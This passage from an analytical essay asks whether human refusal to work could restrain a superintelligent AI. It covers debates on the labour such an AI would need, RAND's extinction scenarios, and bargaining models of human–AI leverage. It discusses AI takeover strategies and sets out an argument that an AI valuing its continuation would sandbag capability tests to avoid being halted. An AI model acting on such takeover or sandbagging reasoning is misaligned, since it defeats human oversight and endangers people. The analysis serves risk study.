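In the debate, Cotra first asked whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces would be enough. Lee thought that running a society this way would take tens of millions. Cotra clarified that she meant millions of bodies, nearly all of them robots, with a few thousand humans doing odd jobs. Lee still thought that was too few humans. He argued that someone has to climb telephone poles, thread cables through crawl spaces and fell trees, and that these jobs are scattered across the world. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine to do the 1 per cent of the work that the robots can't. He was not sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

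The two positions are easier to compare with a starting figure. Suppose the AI's supply chain now takes 30 million people, and compare the number still needed with the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age:

| Share of the work done by robots | People still needed | As a share of working-age people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 1 in 170 |
| 90% | 3 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| 99% | 300,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
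| 99.9% | 30,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |

Cotra's "thousands" therefore requires robots to do about 99.99 per cent of the work, the same level of reliability that Lee found hard to predict for Waymo. If the AI's industry grew tenfold, robots would have to do 99.999 per cent. The table also assumes that leftover tasks can be combined into full-time jobs, which isn't possible at Lee's Chilean mine. If 3 million sites each needed one person on standby, the AI would need 3 million people, even if each worked only a few minutes a day.

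Distance is a weaker obstacle if the AI can move people. Suppose there are 1,000 remote sites, each with 50 people nearby who could do the job, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of being willing. On average, about five sites would have no willing worker, so the AI would have to fly in about five people. Scattered jobs raise the number of people the AI needs, but it would run short of staff only if nearly everyone refused in a great many places.

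### Why the number matters more than the date

An AI population becomes fully self-sufficient when the number of people it needs falls to zero. Refusal would stop being an effective barrier before then, perhaps long before. If the AI needed 30 million people and the number halved every year, it would take about 15 years to fall to 1,000 and another ten to reach zero. During those last ten years the AI would still depend on people, but it would need at most 1,000 and could probably find that many willing to help.

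Cotra wants to know whether an AI would need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because a smaller number would be easier to recruit. Suppose one adult in 10,000 would knowingly work for an AI against everyone else, out of greed, fear or conviction. That is about 500,000 people worldwide, too few to replace a workforce of 30 million but more than 150 times as many as it would take to fill 3,000 jobs.

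Whether the AI still had to hide would also matter. Secret threats against 1,000 people would almost certainly fail, but an AI that already openly controlled territory could keep 1,000 workers under guard, as dictators have done with far more people.

Even if an AI population needed only a few people, their refusal could still matter if their skills were hard to replace. Volunteers from the street could replace 3,000 people who moved boxes, but not the only 3,000 who could run the chip plants. Cotra accordingly asks how much expertise of their own the remaining people would need. A forecast of how many people the AIs would need and how long it would take to train them would be much more useful for judging the effect of refusal than a date for full self-sufficiency.

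Governments could also try to keep the number of people needed high. One proposal is to ban remote control of repair robots and require an operator on site for every ten of them, so that a million robots would need 100,000 people. This would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection. The operators would also need little training, so an AI that could pay or frighten people would find it fairly easy to replace those who refused. Banning robots with human-level dexterity would be easier to check but far more expensive.

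### What an AI could do with what people left behind

The estimate of how many people an AI needs assumes that it depends on something like the present industrial economy. That assumption is part of a wider debate about how much logistics (getting fuel, parts and materials to where they are needed) would hold back a superintelligence.

Sceptics of a quick takeover argue that chips, robots and solar panels depend on long supply chains, which an AI would destroy if it destroyed civilisation. The grid would fail within days or weeks, and the robots would break down soon afterwards. One sceptic guessed that rebuilding would take at least 300 years, with the easy resources gone and very little computing power left. On this view, an AI without something like Drexler's factories would have to spend years gathering robots and hardware first, which would give people time to catch it.

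Their opponents answer with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it controls remotely. It uses the robots to scavenge another chip and panel for a second AI, build a third robot from spare parts, and repair any robot that breaks. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips perhaps as long if kept cool and clean, and the world's data centres contain millions of chips. The AIs eventually make their own chips with electron beams, which is much too slow for a business but needs far simpler machines than the ones TSMC uses. They make up for the slowness by filling warehouses with these machines.

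The main sceptic in this exchange had assumed the AI would need the grid. Once that misunderstanding was cleared up, he agreed it could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. His concession implies that an AI could outlive humanity with far less than a complete automated economy. It might need only enough working machines to restart one before the old parts wore out.

However, the thought experiment strongly favors the AI. It requires robots that can repair each other from the first day, and the evidence on robot hands suggests that ordinary robots could not. Simple grippers last longer, but they might not manage the electronics. The scenario also depends heavily on such a clever AI fitting on a single chip. It also assumes that everyone is dead, so nobody can interfere. Living people could smash two robots and a solar panel in a minute, so an AI that tried this would first have to get rid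 of them or go unnoticed for years.

### Extinction and takeover

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about dependence in a 2025 report. They tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team judged that nuclear weapons would almost certainly leave survivors, but could not rule out engineered diseases or a deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases killing everyone.

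The team concluded that in every case the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. It would need the last because killing everyone is hard. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places, and the AI would have to keep hunting them after society had collapsed. By then the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

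So an AI that tried to wipe out humanity while it still needed human maintainers would probably destroy itself and leave survivors. This protects people even if nobody refuses anything. It also applies to an AI that doesn't value its own survival, because the AI would have to keep working to kill everyone. The protection ends when the AI no longer needs human maintainers, and the von Neumann example suggests that this could happen well before robots run the whole economy. It also depends on the AI judging its own dependence correctly, since one that overestimated its robots could kill billions of people before it failed.

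Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Stalin, whom both sides of the logistics argument discussed, is a useful comparison. He used a position in an existing party, waited, and made and broke alliances until he commanded a country. Its people went on mining coal and driving trains, so he never had to build a civilisation of his own. An AI that followed his example would still need tens of millions of workers, but it would have them because the people in the country it took over would keep working.

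Critics of RAND's approach add that an AI in that position would be in no hurry. It would keep people alive while it needed their labour, so it could have them build robots for as long as it took and consider extinction only afterwards.

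## What bargaining models say about withholding work

An AI that keeps people alive because it needs their labour might still treat them badly. How well it treats them depends on what each side could do if the other stopped cooperating, which is the subject of bargaining theory. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies that theory to humanity and a far more capable AI. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope people and AI will go on needing each other, so that both keep benefiting. Mohseni works out when such a relationship would leave people better off than they were before AI, even if the AI cared nothing for them.

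### When a deal can benefit both sides

In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. Five other quantities matter:

- *κ*, the AI's capability: how much it produces of whatever it wants from each unit of resources
- *θ*, its independence: the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's help, from 0 (none) to 1 (all)
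- *xₕ*: the share that leaves people exactly as well off as before AI
- *x̄*: the share that sustains human workers, institutions and infrastructure
- *γ*: the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help.

Suppose first that people can't impose any cost, so *γ* is zero. If the AI gives them at least *x̄*, they can keep working for it, and it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything, it loses their help and produces *κθ*. So it gains from a deal only if

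*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*, or *x* < 1 − *θ*.

People gain only if their share is larger than *xₕ*. The share must also reach *x̄*, because otherwise they couldn't do the work that the AI is paying for. Some share meets all these conditions exactly when

*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *xₕ*).

In this model, an AI's capability does not affect whether it should accept a deal. An AI that becomes a thousand times as capable produces a thousand times as much, with or without people's help. Take an AI with an independence of 0.5 that is considering whether to give people 30 per cent of the resources. If its capability is 100, it produces 70 with the deal and 50 without. If its capability is 100,000, it produces 70,000 with the deal and 50,000 without. It should accept in both cases. Even a superintelligent AI would therefore have to bargain with its workers unless it could do without them.

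In the numerical examples, Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* is 1 and people hold all the resources, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI's help, they reach the same welfare when *sx* = 1, so *xₕ* = 1/*s*. If AI makes resources five times as productive for people, they need only a fifth of what they had. As long as *x̄* is smaller than 0.2, the limit on independence is 0.8.

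People who can also impose costs are in a better position, because the AI loses more when talks fail. The most it will give up rises from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. In the same example:

| AI's independence (*θ*) | Largest share it would give up for people's work | Cost people must be able to impose (*γ*) to get more than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Any cost at all |
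| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | More than 0.2 |

Refusing to work has no effect on an AI in the last row. People could still protect themselves if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output, for example by attacking its data centres, but the AI would then be giving them part of its output in return for leaving it alone. Its capability also matters again, because destroying 50 units would remove half the output of an AI with a capability of 100, but only a twentieth of the output of an AI with a capability of 1,000. To keep protecting people, their power to do damage has to grow as fast as the AI's capability.

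### A bad deal for people the AI needs

People may end up worse off than before AI even when a deal exists that would benefit both sides. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks failed, which can be much less than they had before. Suppose a breakdown would halve their welfare, because the AI would outbid them for land and energy or because they would have to fight it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them barely more than the remaining half, provided this was enough to keep them working. It could do so even if it depended completely on their work.

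Mohseni traces one possible path along which an AI gains capability, independence and bargaining power together. With *xₕ* at a third, people become worse off than they were once independence reaches about 0.34, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until it reaches 0.67. These numbers are illustrative, and a different path would change both thresholds.

When people refuse to work in order to restrain an AI, how well they can live during the strike matters as much as how the strike affects the AI. If they could live as well as they did before AI, they could not end up worse off than that, however hard the AI bargained. If the AI ran the systems that supplied their food and electricity, they would have to accept much worse terms, even if the AI needed their work just as badly.

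### Suppliers who can be replaced

So far the model has treated humanity as a single party. Mohseni also considers what happens when several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs. Suppose two mining companies each had 100 before AI and would have 50 without a deal, and the AI would pay up to 500 for the ore. If one company asks for 300, the other can ask for 299 and win the contract. They keep undercutting each other until the price is 50. Both end up with half of what they used to have, even though the AI can't do without the ore.

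Suppliers gain from being needed only if they control a chokepoint, meaning an input that the AI can get only from one supplier or from suppliers who act together. The two companies could ask for anything up to 500 if they bargained jointly.

Mohseni's result implies that when an AI can replace the people who refuse, even those who accept the work gain nothing from being needed. It also shows why a boycott is hard to sustain. If one of the two mining companies refuses on principle, the other becomes the only supplier and can charge 500 instead of 50. If nine out of ten companies refused, they would achieve nothing except to make the tenth the only supplier, which would then have the most to gain from breaking the boycott.

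But workers can sometimes control a chokepoint without everyone joining in. The chip plant in the earlier example needs 900 of the 1,000 people able to run it, so any 101 of them can shut it down by refusing to work. A union of that size is far easier to organise than a boycott by every applicant for an errand.

A chokepoint may also protect only the people who control it. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the chips and other inputs that the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI is completely selfish. The rest of the population is already worse off at 0.5 unless the AI cares about people a great deal. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and lose more in a conflict. Still, a chipmaker that could halt an AI might use that power to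 raise its prices, which would leave everyone else no safer.

### Stopping while people still can

If people are going to lose their leverage over AI, it may be rational for them to stop its development while they still have that leverage. Suppose people now get 80 from their dealings with AI, and AI gets 20. Further development would raise the total to 1,000, but by then the AI would need people so little that it would give them only 50. Both sides would gain from a deal that gave people 100 and the AI 900, but once the AI was strong enough to break the deal, nothing would make it keep its promise. People who foresee this do better to stop at 80, although both sides then miss out on a larger gain.

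Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining state may attack a rising one. In Mohseni's version, the case for stopping gets stronger as the future AI becomes more independent and better at bargaining. For one set of numbers, he works through a grid of possible futures. If the AI is selfish, people stop in 65 per cent of these futures even though both sides could have gained by going on. If it cares about people a good deal, the figure rises to 86 per cent, because people then have a better present arrangement to lose. The figure falls to zero only when the AI's goals match theirs almost perfectly.

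People could avoid the dilemma by building a mechanism that held the AI to its promises. They would have to build it early, while they still had the leverage to insist on good terms, and it would have to keep binding the AI even if the AI later became much smarter than the mechanism's designers.

People would also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to do badly in tests on purpose. If continuing is worth 100 to it and testers catch 30 per cent of AIs that hide their abilities, it gains by hiding them whenever it would lose less than 70 by doing so. This applies even to well-meaning AIs, as long as they value continuing, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not reveal whether it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision on capability alone, and recommends tracking how much an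 AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power. Robots and power stations are probably harder to hide than intelligence. But halting is itself a kind of refusal, and the model assumes that humanity can decide on it as one body. Rival companies and governments would first have to agree.

### A superintelligence that pays in advance

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more hopeful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in 2025), he argues that a superintelligence might trade even if it is selfish and too strong for any government to punish. Withholding production matters most in the last of the paper's four cases, which adapts a model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

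In this case the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people mine it. They will deal with each other only once, so the AI has no reason to protect a long relationship. If people mine a large surplus, it takes everything. They therefore mine only what they need for themselves. The AI could steal that, but there is too little to be worth the effort. It could ignore people and use its time on something else, or it could pay in advance for zinc that they will mine later. Let *E* be the value of the trade to the AI and *I* the value of ignoring people. Let *β*, between 0 and 1, measure its patience, so that something worth 100 later is worth 100*β* now. It pays in advance if

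*β* ≥ *I*/*E*.

If the trade is worth 100 and ignoring people is worth 60, any AI with a patience of at least 0.6 will pay.

Nobody has to organise this refusal, because anyone who mines a surplus loses it. Each miner therefore has a selfish reason to produce little, whatever the others do. This is an advantage over a strike, which one willing worker can undermine. Competition could still reduce what the AI has to pay in advance, by Mohseni's argument about replaceable suppliers.

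The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Mohseni's notation, a trade is worth *κ*(1 − *x*) to the AI and going without people is worth *κθ*. Put into Thompson's condition, these give

*β*(1 − *x*) ≥ *θ*.

For a perfectly patient AI, this is almost exactly Mohseni's limit. If people need a fifth of the resources and the AI's patience is 0.9, the limit on independence falls from 0.8 to 0.72. Thompson is more optimistic mainly because his model keeps the value of ignoring people fixed, while Mohseni expects it to rise until the AI has no reason to trade.

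| Assumption | Mohseni | Thompson's one-time trade |
|---|---|---|
| What people can withhold | Work that makes the AI more productive | Goods they have not yet produced |
| What the AI does without them | Produces a fraction *θ* of its full output | Uses its time and resources elsewhere |
| Whether its need for people shrinks | Yes, as it grows more capable | No |
| Whether people act together | Yes, except in the result on suppliers | They don't have to |
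| Whether it can force people to work | Not considered | No |

The last assumption is the weakest part of Thompson's case. An AI that no government can punish could presumably send guards to the mine, especially if it controlled an automated army. It could also take over the mine and dig with its own robots, since the ore is already in the ground even if the refined zinc doesn't exist yet.

Thompson discusses forced labour in a different case, in which a single AI rules people permanently. That AI can either take everything at once, which leaves people little reason to produce more, or tax them moderately every year. Suppose taking everything would yield 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing would yield 40 every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. A digital AI that expects to exist for a very long time probably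 would. Thompson adds that attempts to build short-sighted AI, which some safety researchers favour, could therefore make a powerful AI more destructive.

By the same reasoning, an AI that enslaved people would feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them as long as this increased their output. They would be unable to refuse anything. Their work would protect them from starvation only while it was worth more to the AI than their food.

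### The assumption in dispute

Neither model establishes how long human refusal could hold back a superintelligence. Mohseni openly assumes, without trying to prove, that an AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. He names two developments that would end its dependence on people: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. He also allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case that dependence might never end.

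Mohseni's theorems don't settle how long a superintelligence would need people. Lee could accept them all and still expect it to take fifty years, while Yudkowsky and Soares could accept them and expect independence to reach 1 soon after superintelligence arrives. The evidence on robots, repairs and know-how bears on which of them is right. But the theorems do show that capability drops out, so an AI's intelligence alone doesn't establish that nobody could usefully refuse it.

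An AI's independence is also hard to describe with a single number, because it depends on how long the AI can wait. Suppose a complete strike cut an AI's output to 10 per cent for three years, after which it had replaced everyone and output recovered fully. Over 30 years it would still produce 91 per cent of what it could have produced with people's help. That is above the limit of 0.8, even though the AI depended on people for most of its output when the strike began. Patience would make an AI that could rebuild willing to sit out a strike, whereas it makes Thompson's AI willing to pay for zinc that arrives later. The strikers' best hope would be to cut the AI's output so far that it couldn't rebuild at all, for example by shutting down its electricity.

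Both models also assume that people know whom they are bargaining with. An AI that hired workers through ordinary companies would pay them ordinary wages, and none of them would think to ask for a share of the world's resources. Both models measure how well people live rather than who is in control, so a deal could make everyone richer and still leave the AI in charge.

### Comparative advantage

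A well-known argument in economics suggests that AI would always have a use for human labour. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies it to AI that is better than people at everything. In his example, a certain amount of computing power is worth $1,000 an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor is worth only $200. It makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patients, because each hour the AI spends on patients produces $1,000 less than an hour of engineering. Economists call this comparative advantage. It doesn't disappear as AI improves, provided that something specific to AI, such as the supply of chips, limits how much AI there can be.

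Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so that *θ* is less than 1. People stay as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need. If the human doctor and the AI engineer in Smith's example were the whole economy, they would together produce $2,200 an hour. If the doctor refused to work, the AI would still produce $2,000, so its independence, *θ*, would be about 0.91. The doctor has a job that the AI would rather not do, but the AI would give up at most 9 per cent of the resources to keep her in it.

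A further problem arises if people and AI compete for the same land or energy. If the energy that supports the doctor could run $300 worth of AI an hour, an AI that cared only about output would take it. Smith himself makes this exception and gives the example of horses, which could still pull things when motor vehicles arrived but needed too much land and care to be worth keeping. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds that the principle can hold even when wages are too low to buy food.

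Smith thinks this outcome is unlikely, partly because turning energy into computing power is difficult and expensive, and partly because governments would step in. In his 2026 repost of the essay, he favours laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. These are sensible answers for an economy that people govern, but governments could enforce such laws against an AI attempting a takeover only if they had enough power over it.

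Smith also describes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which skilled workers stay very valuable until machines take over the last task, and then wages collapse. If leverage follows the same pattern, people would have the most leverage just before they lost it. They might take high wages as a sign that they were safe when they had little time left to use that leverage.

### An AI that needs nobody

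Losing leverage would matter less if an independent AI had no reason to harm anyone, as the researcher Matthew Barnett argues in a comment under his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). In his view, as people become less important to the economy, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to, because people are no longer in the way. For example, hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to fight them.

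One objection is that people destroy wild animals' habitats without any quarrel with the animals, and AIs could treat humans the same way. Barnett thinks humans would do better than animals for three reasons. They can negotiate and make agreements. AIs might develop a norm against harming weaker agents, since each of them could one day be the weaker one. And people might enhance their own abilities, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. He expects humans to get at least a comfortable retirement, but he doesn't rely on their labour to provide it, and he puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. People would live on investments, welfare or charity, so they would need the AIs to respect their property or care about them.

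Barnett was replying to Steven Byrnes, who had argued in the same discussion that peaceful bargains turn into extortion as people have less to offer. In the end, Byrnes wrote, the AIs could demand everything in return for a painless death, and accepting would still be better than fighting. Barnett grants that extortion could happen, but doubts that it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because he expects AIs to create so much new wealth. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people keep what they had if the AI can get all it wants without touching their resources. But an AI that always wants more would want those resources too, and could outbid people for them. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why they expect an AI to keep wanting more. An AI may have many goals it can fully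 satisfy, but a single goal that it can't is enough to make it want everything.

Sparing humanity might take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth with asking a man who has $170 billion for $77. The man can afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues instead that if sparing people takes so little, even a very slight preference for or against their survival will decide the outcome, so the debate should be about whether an AI would have such a preference.

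Mohseni's equations show when a slight preference is enough. Suppose an AI needs nobody and puts a weight *α* on human welfare and 1 − *α* on its own goal. To leave people better off than before AI, it needs at least

*α* = *κxₕ* / (*κxₕ* + 0.63).

If the AI's capability is 10,000 and people need a fifth of the resources, the weight must be above 0.999. If people need only a trillionth, because the AI has spread far beyond Earth, a weight of less than one in ten million is enough. Christiano's argument works if the share people need shrinks faster than the AI's use for resources grows. It is least reassuring in the early years, when the AI has only Earth's resources and people still need a large share of them.

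Even a comfortable retirement might not satisfy people who want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni finds that an AI with limited appetites will still let people correct it only if it cares about them to some extent, since correction could stop it from reaching its goals. It has to care more if their methods of correction work better.
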